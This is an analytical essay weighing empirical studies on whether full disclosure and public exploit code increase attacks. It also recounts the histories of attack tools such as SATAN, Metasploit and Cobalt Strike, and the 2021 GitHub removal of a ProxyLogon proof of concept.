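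The fixed-effects figures also have a weakness, because few flaws seem to have gone from secret to published without a patch. The number of published flaws without a patch stayed between 78 and 80 throughout, and 77 flaws in the sample never received a patch, so this group probably consisted of much the same flaws all year. The number of secret flaws fell from 38 to 5, while the number of patched ones rose from 210 to 244. Most flaws that became public therefore seem to have been published together with a patch, as they would be under coordinated disclosure. The fixed-effects estimate for that change is an increase of 0.28 attacks a day, and it probably rests on more cases than the other two estimates.

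Arora and colleagues then added the time since publication and since the patch, using a Tobit model, which suits data with many zeros. They found that attacks were most frequent soon after publication and then declined. Patching a flaw that was already public cut attacks by about 31 per host per day, after which they slowly rose again. A drop is plausible, but one of that size cannot be typical, because published flaws in the sample averaged fewer than one attack per host per day.

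The paper's most direct evidence that attackers learn from patches is the time to first attack, which averaged 40 days for flaws published without a patch and 16 days for flaws published with one. Arora and colleagues inferred that patches gave attackers new information that helped them build exploits faster. This fits the Bugtraq moderator's earlier remarks about attackers studying patches, as well as the rise in the fixed-effects regression. But the averages are hard to trust. The honeypot data had gaps of up to four months between periods, so many first attacks must have gone unseen. And by the paper's own figures, every published, unpatched flaw that drew an attack had already been public for at least 95 days at the start of the period in which the attack was recorded, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 40.

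Secret flaws drew 0.55 attacks a day in the raw data, more than either of the other groups. If that figure is right, it supports Rauch's claim that attackers often know about flaws before the public does. But some of those attacks could have been misclassified, because a signature for one flaw may match an attack on a similar, older one.

Even perfect counts would not show what caused the attacks. Attacks may have prompted some of the disclosures and patches, as in the study of vendors' patching, and comparing each flaw with itself over time does not remove this problem.

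### The same number of attacks, sooner

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data and compared flaws published through full disclosure with flaws published through limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. The data were alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which watch a network and raise an alert when traffic looks like an attack. *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016), a post for the LSE Business Review, put the total at 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms.

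The firms were all clients of one American security company, and the alerts date from 2006 and 2007. According to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya, the researchers added details of each flaw from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and then fitted three kinds of model. The first traced how attacks on a flaw spread through the firms over time, much as economists trace the spread of a new product. The second, a hazard model like the one used to study vendors' patching, estimated the daily risk that a firm would face its first attack. The third modeled the number of attacks.

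Full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but attacks on a fully disclosed flaw started sooner, ended sooner and were more frequent in between. They also spread faster and reached more firms, and the daily risk of a first attack was higher.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also used alerts from 960 clients of a US security provider, but found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total number of attacks. The effect on volume is therefore probably close to zero, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the analysis. Both papers found that attacks spread faster after immediate disclosure.

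This design has the same trouble establishing cause, because finders chose how to disclose each flaw. Flaws that are easy to find and exploit may also be disclosed differently from obscure ones. The researchers could adjust for the characteristics in the database, but not for everything a finder knew. A signature-based detection system also can't record attacks on a flaw until someone has written a signature for it. Full disclosure gives signature writers the details on the first day, so attacks may be detected sooner as well as start sooner. An analysis has to account for the date of each signature to distinguish earlier attacks from earlier detection.

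Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many vulnerabilities. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may deliberately target busy periods, when security staff must divide their attention. The same pattern would appear if attackers behaved as usual and defenders took longer to respond. Either way, it suggests that publishing a flaw without warning does more harm when defenders already have too much to do. AI has made busy periods more common, but Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that firms with early access to one AI model more than doubled their disclosures with no rise in the number of flaws exploited.

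An unchanged total seems to conflict with a well-known result by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), they searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold.

The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Bilge and Dumitraș compared the same flaws before and after they became public, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making flaws public, and attackers eventually found out under both. It is quite possible that publicity brings many attacks and that the choice between full and limited disclosure mainly affects when they come. The 100,000-fold rise is a poor estimate for an ordinary flaw that no attacker knew about before it was published. It was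 the largest rise in a small group of flaws, and it started from a low base because intruders use a zero-day sparingly when they want to keep it secret.

The unchanged total therefore does not show that a flaw that stayed secret permanently would have drawn as many attacks. It is also weak evidence about the effect of exploit code, which only some full disclosures include. The honeypot study recorded whether an exploit was available and found no clear effect, but it counted written explanations as exploits.

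### Why the timing of attacks matters

Both studies counted attempts, and most attempts do no damage. Nobody loses anything when an attacker breaks into a honeypot, and an intrusion-detection system may raise an alert about an attack on a server that its owner has already patched. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that attacks could increase while damage stayed low, because users might already have patched. A careful intruder who wants one company's files also has no reason to attack a honeypot, and Arora and colleagues warned that honeypots may over-represent trivial attacks and under-represent sophisticated ones.

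Some attempts are not hostile. After researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library, in December 2021, both security researchers and attackers began scanning the internet for it. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026), early studies of the traffic had to separate harmless research probes from malicious attempts. A study that skips this step will overstate how many attacks publication causes, because publication also prompts the researchers' scans.

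Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, measured how much attack traffic defenders could have stopped. They ran about 300 cloud servers at a time and kept replacing them, so that between March 2021 and March 2023 the servers received traffic at about 5 million internet addresses. They identified attacks on 63 newly published vulnerabilities in that traffic. Coordinated disclosure succeeded only 56% of the time by an earlier method that scores the order of events for each flaw, such as whether a fix came before the first attack. But existing detection rules would have blocked 95% of the attack traffic reaching a server.

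The gap between 56% and 95% makes sense if a few attacks come very early and most come later. One attack before the defence is ready counts as a failure for that flaw, even if thousands more come after the new rule is in place. The 95% figure depends on rules being installed automatically, and an office without a detection system gets no benefit from them. Even so, the gap shows that a total can mislead, because the harm depends heavily on the small share of attempts that arrive before people have protected themselves.

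Earlier attacks can therefore do more harm even if their number stays the same. In the following invented example, attackers try to break into Postroom servers 9,000 times in the three months after the patch. Most attempts come in the first month in one case and in the third month in the other.

| Month after patch | Servers still unpatched | Early attacks: attempts | Early attacks: reach an unpatched server | Late attacks: attempts | Late attacks: reach an unpatched server |
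|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 6,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Second | 40% | 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Third | 30% | 1,000 | 300 | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Total | | 9,000 | 4,700 | 9,000 | 3,200 |

The early attacks are nearly 50% more likely than the late ones to reach an unpatched server. The difference would be larger if publication came before the patch, because every server would then be vulnerable when the attacks began. The harm also depends on how many organisations the attacks reach. Nine thousand attempts against 900 offices will probably do more damage than the same number against 90, since the first break-in at an office usually harms it more than the tenth. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure increased the number of firms attacked, so harm could rise for this reason too, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

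The example assumes, however, that customers patch at the same speed in both cases, but supporters of full disclosure say that publicity makes people patch faster. If the early attacks caused such alarm that only 35% of servers were still unpatched in the first month, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, the early attacks would reach an unpatched server 2,600 times. Full disclosure would then do less harm than limited disclosure, despite the early rush of attacks.

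In a 2016 post, Ransbotham and Mitra argued that attackers give up on a flaw when attacks stop working, so the earlier end of attacks suggests that full disclosure also gets countermeasures into place sooner. For that reason, they did not conclude that limited disclosure is better. But attacks might also end early because attackers had already broken into most of the vulnerable machines they could reach, or had moved on to a newer flaw. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with alerts alone. They would also need records of which machines had the patch on the day each attack arrived.

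## What does working exploit code add for attackers and for defenders?

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, or about one in 24. The median delay before an exploit appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority came out much later. Some types of flaw were far more likely than others to get an exploit.

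Attackers do not use all of this code, and they do not always need it. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covered 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of them, 3.7% showed evidence of exploitation in the wild, and 1.3% had both. These figures imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and 2.6% of those without it, and that about two thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code. Kenna counted both simple proofs of concept and finished attacks as exploit code, so its figures can't show how much finished attacks add.

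### Attacks on flaws with and without public code

Working code makes an attack cheaper. When an exploit cost $2,000 to develop, attacking Postroom was profitable only until 58% of customers had patched. With free, working code, the same attack is profitable until 98% have patched. Working code also lets people who could never have written an exploit carry out the attack.

Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned two studies relevant to the size of this effect. The Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, did the analysis, mostly with data that Kenna supplied. Kenna reported in 2021 that exploited vulnerabilities with public exploit code averaged nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without it, and that attacks on them reached six times as many organisations. It also advised defenders to track the release of exploit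 code and fix those flaws first. Kenna's commercial interest in that advice is a reason to examine the conclusions closely, although the numbers may still be right.

A gap of this size could appear even if public code had no effect on attacks. Suppose that ten of 100 flaws are easy to exploit reliably, and that attackers attack each of these 10,000 times but each of the other 90 only 100 times. Exploit writers prefer the easy flaws too, so they publish code for eight of the ten and for eight of the other 90. Flaws with public code then average 5,050 attacks and flaws without it about 336, a fifteenfold difference.

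To test this kind of explanation, Cyentia's analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, which are among the most useful to intruders, and the gap grew to nearly thirtyfold. So the gap does not come simply from comparing these flaws with less useful types. Popularity may not explain much of it either, because Kenna Security's earlier *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) found only a very weak correlation between how widely organisations used a product and how often attackers targeted it. But neither study adjusted for how easy the flaws were to exploit, which can differ greatly even among flaws of the same type in equally popular products.

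Public code can also help people write signatures that detect attacks, so the counts may miss attacks on flaws without public code. Some of the recorded attacks on flaws with public code are actually tests by defenders, who run the exploit against their own networks and set off the same alarms. Kenna Security acknowledged that its data included such tests but did not estimate how many.

The order of events gives a little evidence about whether public exploit code leads to attacks. Among the 2019 vulnerabilities in the earlier study that had both public code and recorded attacks, the attacks came first in 21% of cases, so the code cannot have started them. runZero's *KEVology*, a security company's analysis of the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, reports that widely available exploit tools often predate a flaw's listing by days, weeks or even years. But attacks may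 begin long before a flaw is listed, and code that comes before an attack may not have caused it.

The code very likely accounts for some of the fifteenfold difference, because a finished exploit saves a lot of work. But its effect is probably well below fifteenfold, because attackers' preferences and better detection would also widen the gap.

### Code released before the patch

Supporters of coordinated disclosure object most strongly to exploits published before a patch. The 2020 study compared these with exploits published afterwards, using the 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 for which it had evidence of exploitation. When exploit code came before the patch, the timeline of exploitation was an average of 47 days earlier. In 2021 the average was 98 days and the median was 90.

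These figures measure the average distance between two curves, one for early code and one for late code, not the change in the date of the first attack. In 2020 the analysts drew the curves to show how attacks on a flaw spread, from the first organisation to detect one to the last. The later study covered more vulnerabilities and followed them for up to two years. Its two curves moved further apart over time, so the longer study period gave a larger average. For this reason, Kenna Security told readers not to make too much of the difference between 47 and 98.

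A more serious problem is that the analysts counted time from the day of the patch. In the following invented example, two vendors have similar flaws, and attackers treat both flaws identically.

| | Prompt vendor | Slow vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch released | Day 10 | Day 70 |
| Exploit code published | Day 30, after the patch | Day 30, before the patch |
| Attacks begin | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Start of attacks, counted from the patch | 50 days after | 10 days before |

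The slow vendor's late patch fully explains why attacks seem to start 60 days earlier when the code comes first. Its customers are worse off because attacks begin before they can patch, but withholding the code would not have helped them in this example.

Early exploit code is probably more common when vendors are slow. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept and found that the vendor's response influenced their disclosure decisions most. Several had published after a vendor ignored or dismissed them. The early-code group in Kenna's data may therefore include unusually many vendors that were slow to fix flaws, and perhaps also bad at telling customers about them.

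This could also explain why users did not seem to patch faster when exploit code came out early. In the 2021 study, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came before the patch and 53 days when it came after. The analysts counted from the flaw's publication, so some of the extra time could have been spent waiting for a patch. However, the 2020 study counted from the patch's release and also found that fixes were slower after early code. Together, the studies are fair evidence that releasing code early does not speed up patching. They don't show whether users patch faster with public code than without any, because both groups eventually had code. Kenna also concluded that early code does not make vendors release patches faster, but it had measured only how quickly customers installed them.

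The 2021 study then tested whether early code merely reveals attacks sooner. If new signatures were exposing attacks already under way, detections should jump on the day a signature comes into use. For 17% of vulnerabilities, at least one organisation detected an attack on that day, but the day accounted for less than 0.2% of all detected exploitation. Kenna took the second figure as a sign that few attacks had been hidden. This is weak evidence, because if attacks were spread evenly over two years, any one day would have only 0.14% of them. Kenna's better evidence was that signatures tended to arrive more slowly when code preceded the patch, so faster signatures can't explain why the attacks appeared earlier. Kenna suspected that releasing an exploit first disrupts the coordination that normally gets signatures out quickly.

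Kenna's public claims were stronger than this evidence. The 2020 study offered three possible interpretations and warned that other factors might explain the result, but the headline of Kenna Security's press release, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), said that attackers gained a 47-day advantage. A year later, Kenna said that it had ruled out every other explanation, although it had tested only two.

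The practical argument against releasing code before a patch is stronger than the argument from the 98-day figure. Until a patch exists, even the most careful users can protect themselves only with temporary measures, and few people use those. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 web servers after the announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts connections. Switching off one outdated feature removed the danger and had almost no drawbacks, but no more than ten servers ever appeared to have it switched off, possibly because many vendors' notices didn't mention that only that feature was at risk. Rescorla concluded that disclosure before a fix mainly hurts the people who would have installed the fix promptly.

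### Whether attacks get people to patch

Rescorla's study nearly supplied the patching figures that Culp and his opponents had lacked. The OpenSSL flaw and its patch became public on 30 July 2002, and a worm called Slapper began using the flaw in mid-September. Rescorla checked the servers twice a day throughout.

A simple formula described the first round of patching well. With t as the number of days since the announcement, the percentage of servers still vulnerable was roughly

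V(t) = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

This gives a vulnerable share of 68% after two weeks and about 60% after six, when the curve is almost flat. Patching resumed when news of the worm arrived, and Rescorla projected that the vulnerable share would level off at about 32%. He estimated that roughly a third of administrators act when they hear of a flaw, another third wait for an attack, and the rest do nothing. Sean Donelan (2004) described a similar pattern in a message to a mailing list for network engineers. He called it the "40/40 rule" because about 40% of people patched before an exploit and about 40% after it.

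The increase in patching after the Slapper worm is convincing because patching had almost stopped before the worm appeared. But this is a single case, and some decisions covered many servers at once. One hosting company, for example, patched all of its servers, but only after Slapper appeared. More importantly, Slapper was already breaking into machines, and an exploit posted on a website would probably frighten fewer people.

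Rescorla's numbers can still be used to work out how much added risk would cancel the benefit of publishing an exploit. Suppose publication led as many people to act as Slapper did, cutting vulnerable servers from 600 in every 1,000 to 320, and that they all acted at once. Publication would then reduce break-ins only if it multiplied the risk to each remaining vulnerable server by less than 600/320, or about 1.9. Kenna found that attacks reached six times as many organisations when code was public. Even if selection and better detection accounted for most of that difference, publication would increase break-ins if the code itself doubled the risk.

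The answer changes if attackers would have broken into more than about half of the unpatched servers anyway. In that case, the risk to each server could not double, so an alarm as effective as Slapper would reduce the total number of break-ins. The supporters' case therefore depends heavily on attackers already having their own exploits.

Rescorla's figures also bear on how long to hold an exploit back after a patch. In the first round, nearly everyone who was going to patch had done so within three weeks, and he concluded that full details should come out within a month or not at all. The organisations in Kenna's 2020 study kept patching for longer, fixing half of their vulnerable systems about a month after the patch and 80% after about five months. When organisations patch at this pace, holding an exploit back for a second or third month would still protect many systems.

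Some defenders now formally treat public exploit code as a reason to fix a flaw sooner. SSVC, a scheme for deciding which flaws to fix first, has an *Exploitation* category that separates flaws with no known exploit, flaws with a public proof of concept, and flaws under active attack. This can help defenders focus on the right flaws, but it should not count entirely as a benefit of publishing. If a proof of concept makes a flaw urgent partly by making attacks easier, some of the defenders' work on that flaw goes into undoing the harm of releasing the code.

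### What defenders do with an exploit

Defenders can use exploit code for more than raising an alarm. In *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, a researcher who builds protective software gave two main arguments for releasing full exploits once the vendor has had a fair chance to patch.

The first is testing. Crash code is hard to test with, whereas a reliable exploit can do something harmless, such as writing a line in Postroom's log. If the line appears, the server is vulnerable. A programmer can run the same test on every later version, in case someone accidentally brings the flaw back. The researcher admitted to lacking the skill to write such exploits from a description, and believed that many people who build defences lack it too. A failed exploit doesn't prove that the server is safe, however, because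 it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the patch.

Testing does not always require a full exploit. The OpenSSL patches did not change the program's version number, so Rescorla could not use it to tell which servers had been patched. He used a probe that revealed the flaw without damaging the server. A vendor or security company could distribute a similar tool, which would let administrators check whether their systems were vulnerable without giving attackers a finished exploit. But somebody has to understand the flaw well enough to write the tool, and not every flaw can be tested harmlessly. Rescorla's probes also looked like attacks to intrusion-detection systems, and two administrators complained.

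The other argument for publishing exploits is that defenders can learn from them. People who design operating systems and programming tools can compare many exploits, find techniques the exploits share, and then block a technique instead of a single flaw. This is a good reason to publish exploits eventually, but little reason to publish them in the first weeks after a patch, when many users are still exposed, because such protections take much longer than that to design and distribute.

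Detection is more urgent. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* (2026), Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argued, much as Weld Pond did, that secrecy favours attackers who can do without public code. If researchers withhold exploits, he wrote, defenders can't study the attack or test whether their systems would detect it. He added that AI can now turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds. Rapid7 sells security products and maintains a well-known collection of exploits, so it has an interest in the outcome of this debate.

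McKee gave no measurements, and his opening example shows how publication can help attackers. In December 2025 attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, against more than 50 organisations within hours. Kenna found that signatures came more slowly when exploit code was released before a patch. This also weakens McKee's case, but only for such early releases, and the finding dates from a time when people wrote most rules by hand. If AI can write a good rule from an exploit, it may also be able to write one from the patch or a detailed description. Defenders would then lose less when a researcher withholds the code.

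### Fake exploits

Defenders who download exploits also risk being attacked. Some collections, such as Exploit-DB, check the code they offer, but anyone can post a supposed exploit on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and some of these programs attack the person who runs them. One fake exploit for a Windows flaw installed a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer, on security analysts' machines.

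*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) estimates how many proofs of concept on GitHub are malicious. The researchers collected 20,423 unique repositories, or project folders, that offered proofs of concept for vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2024. Their tool looked for suspicious contents, such as precompiled programs and links to fixed web addresses, which a genuine exploit seldom needs. It flagged 4,839 repositories for one of these two signs. An analyst examined a sample of 312 of these and confirmed that 33 were malicious. Applying that rate to all the flagged repositories gives about 508 malicious ones, or 2.5% of the collection.

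The researchers called this a lower bound, because the analyst confirmed only cases that existing security services had also flagged. The analyst found no malicious code in another 100 repositories that the tool had passed as clean, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%. Even if only 2.5% of exploits were malicious, someone who ran 30 chosen at random would have about an even chance of running at least one. A careful tester reads the code first or uses a vetted collection, but people in a hurry may do neither.

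### The ProxyLogon dispute

In March 2021, GitHub was at the centre of a dispute over a genuine exploit. State-backed hackers had been breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers since January, using a group of flaws now known as ProxyLogon. By the time of the dispute, the flaws had led to as many as 100,000 server infections, according to *Critics fume after Github removes exploit code for Exchange vulnerabilities* (l33tdawg, 2021), a copy of an Ars Technica report. Microsoft released patches in early March. About a week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours, according to VICE's *Researcher publishes code to exploit Microsoft Exchange vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

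Jang had made the code less useful to novices. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) quoted him as saying that it would not run correctly as posted but needed only slight changes to work. Some analysts told CyberScoop that it could still help more attackers use the flaws, while Jang defended it as a way to push organisations to act. GitHub said it was protecting servers under heavy attack.

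Some researchers accused GitHub of a double standard for removing the exploit while hosting exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, replied that he had seen GitHub remove those too, according to Packet Storm's copy of the Ars Technica report. Tavis Ormandy of Google regretted that nobody could share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Tenable, a security company, complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal had stopped defenders from studying the exploit while attacks continued.

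Tenable's complaint partly conflicts with its other argument, that removing the code from GitHub did not make it unavailable. Copies remained elsewhere, including on the rival site GitLab, as Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021) noted. Determined defenders and attackers could still find one, so the removal probably mattered most to people who would not look very hard, whether busy administrators or unskilled criminals. Nobody seems to have measured how many of either group it stopped.

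ProxyLogon also shows how a simple comparison of attacks can mislead. A study like Kenna's would count it as a vulnerability with public code and an enormous number of attacks, but many of those attacks came before Jang published his code. Estimating how much the code added would require comparing the number of new attackers before and after its release.

GitHub asked security researchers for comments in April and then changed its rules. G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* reported that the new policy let GitHub take down proofs of concept that attackers were using. GitHub seems to use this power rarely. When El Yadmani and colleagues checked 92,602 repositories in March 2025, owners had taken down 7,843, but GitHub had removed only five for breaking its terms of service. Their count would miss anything GitHub had removed before they collected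 the data. The 92,602 repositories contained only 20,423 different versions, an average of more than four copies of each, so removing a single copy would often achieve little.

### Why exploit developers publish or hold back

The developers whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed disagreed on what a proof of concept should do. Some thought showing a crash was enough. One developer's ideal was a program that took over a system as soon as the user typed in its address. Several enjoyed the technical challenge of a complete attack or saw it as proof of their skill, and the researchers noted that this pride leads to both better research and more dangerous code. One developer compared an exploit to a knife, which its maker can't stop other people from misusing.

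Many nevertheless limited what they released. One first gave users a few months to install the patch, and another kept finished attacks private for a year or two. Some trusted a national response team more than the vendor. One rarely gave his code even to vendors, because he had heard of exploits appearing online days after someone submitted them in confidence. Another saw a full exploit he had helped write fall into the wrong hands and harm several organisations, and later distanced himself from the work.

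Legal risk and money also mattered. One developer avoided zero-days because of the law, while another had sold exploits and had once kept a Facebook flaw secret for about two months so that he could use it himself. He also said that Microsoft ignored his first report of a flaw, so he put the code online, and Microsoft released a patch three days later. Stories like this persuaded Weld Pond's generation that publication works, but Microsoft may already have been preparing the patch, and developers are more likely to remember cases where publishing seemed to succeed.

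Sixteen volunteers, all men and many recruited through professional networks, can't show how common any of these choices is. People who write exploits for criminals were also unlikely to answer a university's invitation. The interviews are better evidence of what might change a developer's mind. A vendor that answers politely and reports its progress gives the developer a reason to wait, and this takes far less effort than trying to remove an exploit after people have copied it. The researchers recommended that vendors acknowledge reports within 48 hours and publicly credit exploit writers, as they do the people who find flaws.

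## What happened when attack tools were released to everyone?

An exploit for Postroom works only on Postroom, and it becomes less useful as customers install the patch. A general attack tool works on many kinds of target, so attackers can keep using it after any one flaw is patched. The same is true of an exploit-writing system, so the history of general tools is a closer precedent for releasing such a system than the history of any single exploit.

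### SATAN

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, for free. It examined machines over a network and listed their known weaknesses, but did not break into them. An expert could make the same checks by hand, but SATAN let someone with much less knowledge check a whole network.

One industry analyst compared SATAN's release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses. According to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, the security expert Donn Parker expected to see the internet "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Farmer agreed that some people would suffer serious damage. But he also predicted that SATAN would improve security by forcing managers to fix known flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* report on his firing by Silicon Graphics. CERT warned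 that both intruders and administrators were likely to use the program.

People downloaded more than 10,000 copies of SATAN within a few weeks. A month after the release, Parker admitted that his prediction had not come true, though he thought it still might. Pessimists Archive presents the episode as a needless panic, in a post that a free-speech group sponsored. The internet survived, but nobody seems to have counted the break-ins that SATAN caused or prevented. Withholding it would not have kept it from every attacker, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy.

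Like Parker's fears, Farmer's hopes mostly did not come true. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* describes his survey of about 2,200 systems, which he scanned with SATAN in late 1996. The survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations* page reports significant security problems on 65% of 1,734 prominent hosts, including those of banks, newspapers and federal agencies, compared with 33% of 469 hosts chosen at random. Without a survey from before the release, we can't tell whether SATAN had reduced these numbers. But the prominent sites had had more than a year and a half to run a free program that would have found many of the problems, and most had not fixed them. Few seemed to be watching for attacks, either. Farmer's scans were suspicious enough to set off common alarms, yet he received only three emails about them, according to *Testing methodology*.

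### Metasploit

SATAN found weak machines, but the user had to work out how to break into them. Metasploit, which the programmer HD Moore first released in 2003, also supplies the exploits. It keeps the code that gets into a machine separate from the code that runs once inside, so a new exploit can work with parts that other people have already written. The user doesn't need to understand how either part works. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and sells an extended version, but the main program is still free and open source.

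In 2011 the security analyst Joshua Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which held that a casual attacker's power grows at the rate of Metasploit. A casual defender's power should grow too, since an administrator can use Metasploit to check whether an attack would work on her own server. Neither claim has had a good test. Comparing attacks on flaws that Metasploit covers with attacks on other flaws would have the same problem as Kenna's study of public exploit code, because exploit writers and attackers probably favour the same flaws.

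Researchers can count control servers, the machines that intruders and testers use to send commands to computers they have entered. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Metasploit ranked second among attack tools and accounted for more than 10% of the control servers that the firm linked to such tools. But Recorded Future believes that people use most of these tools for both legitimate and malicious purposes, so some of the servers belong to professional testers.

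### What attackers take from public tools

Security professionals call programs like Metasploit "offensive security tools", and they have argued for years about whether to publish them. Critics say that free tools spare attackers the work of developing their own. They also complain that attackers can hide among legitimate tests, according to *malware gangs love open source* (2020), a copy of a ZDNet article. Supporters reply that the tools teach defenders what to expect, keep professional testers up to date and help train newcomers. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, observed that there was very little evidence for either view.

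Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, wrote a program that compiled public attack code in many different ways to learn what it would look like inside finished malware. He then searched Intezer's database for matches. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reported that he checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that researchers had already linked to particular groups. He added another 29 tools from published reports.

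Litvak found groups at every skill level reusing published code, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave away its origin. Better criminals adapted the code to their needs. The most sophisticated groups, many of them state-sponsored, built it into their own toolsets or made subtle use of public frameworks. One such group, Turla, had used Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its break-ins. According to Litvak, if an attempt failed, investigators would find only the traces of a program anyone could have used. This benefit falls outside the old argument about script kiddies, because Turla did not need help writing code.

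The study shows which groups used a tool, but not how many attacks the tool made possible. A group that copied public code might otherwise have spent some time and money writing its own. Litvak also told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits of these tools was missing. He was especially doubtful about remote-control programs, because they give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in.

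Reuse can also help defenders, because a detection rule for one public tool can catch every group that copies its code. Intezer used this method to find many samples of the Lazarus group's malware that almost no security product had detected. Intezer has a commercial interest in such detection, but its finding supports the tool authors' case better than general claims about education do.

The developers of Empire, one of the remote-control tools that Litvak found attackers using most, gave a more specific defence when they stopped work on it in 2019. They had written it to draw attention to attacks that used PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, which advanced attackers were already exploiting, and they considered that job done. Microsoft had by then added much better logging and detection to PowerShell, though it is hard to know how much of this was a response to Empire. Empire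 stayed in circulation, and another security company soon released new versions of it.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike's history shows how well a seller can restrict such a tool to defenders. The program dates from 2012. Once professional testers have entered a network, they use it to control the machines there and imitate what an intruder would do next. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and limits what they may do with it.

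Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike anyway. According to the National Crime Agency (2024), unlicensed copies have been known since the mid-2010s as the "go-to" tool for network intrusions. Bitdefender's *34 Cracked Versions of Cobalt Strike Hacking Tool Found in the Wild* reported that the cracked versions Google found in 2022 were as powerful as the paid ones but hard to upgrade. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft had also seen groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. Vetting may still have kept many criminals away from the newest version, which matters if security software can recognise the old ones.

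On 31 March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security organisation to disrupt the servers behind pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft expected this to slow attackers down, but also expected them to try to recover. In June 2024 police in several countries flagged 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593 of them. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported in early 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years.

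Other firms' figures also point to a decline, though they differ on its size and timing. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranked Cobalt Strike's program for controlling a victim's computer fourth among the malware that the firm's investigators encountered most often in 2025, after five years in first place. Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers fell from about two thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because the firm had begun tracking more tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) still ranked Cobalt Strike first among all malware in the second half of 2025, but the results for the next six months were very different.

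| Control servers | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| These three tools together | 5,870 | 4,475 | −24% |
| All types of malware | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

*Servers that Spamhaus detected.*

Sliver and Havoc do much the same job as Cobalt Strike, but anyone can download them for free. The three tools together declined slightly less than control servers in general, so these figures don't suggest that attackers were abandoning this kind of tool. Many seem to have switched tools instead. Spamhaus did not determine whether the takedowns or attackers' preferences explained the fall in Cobalt Strike.

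These counts also depend on what each firm can detect. Metasploit, second in Recorded Future's ranking of attack tools for 2025, does not appear in Spamhaus's top twenty. Recorded Future (2026) still listed Cobalt Strike among the tools most often associated with activity after a break-in during the first half of 2026. The crackdown may have done good even if attackers only switched tools, since switching takes time and some of them probably made mistakes with unfamiliar software. Finding out would require measuring whether ransomware attacks became less frequent or less successful, which none of these reports does.

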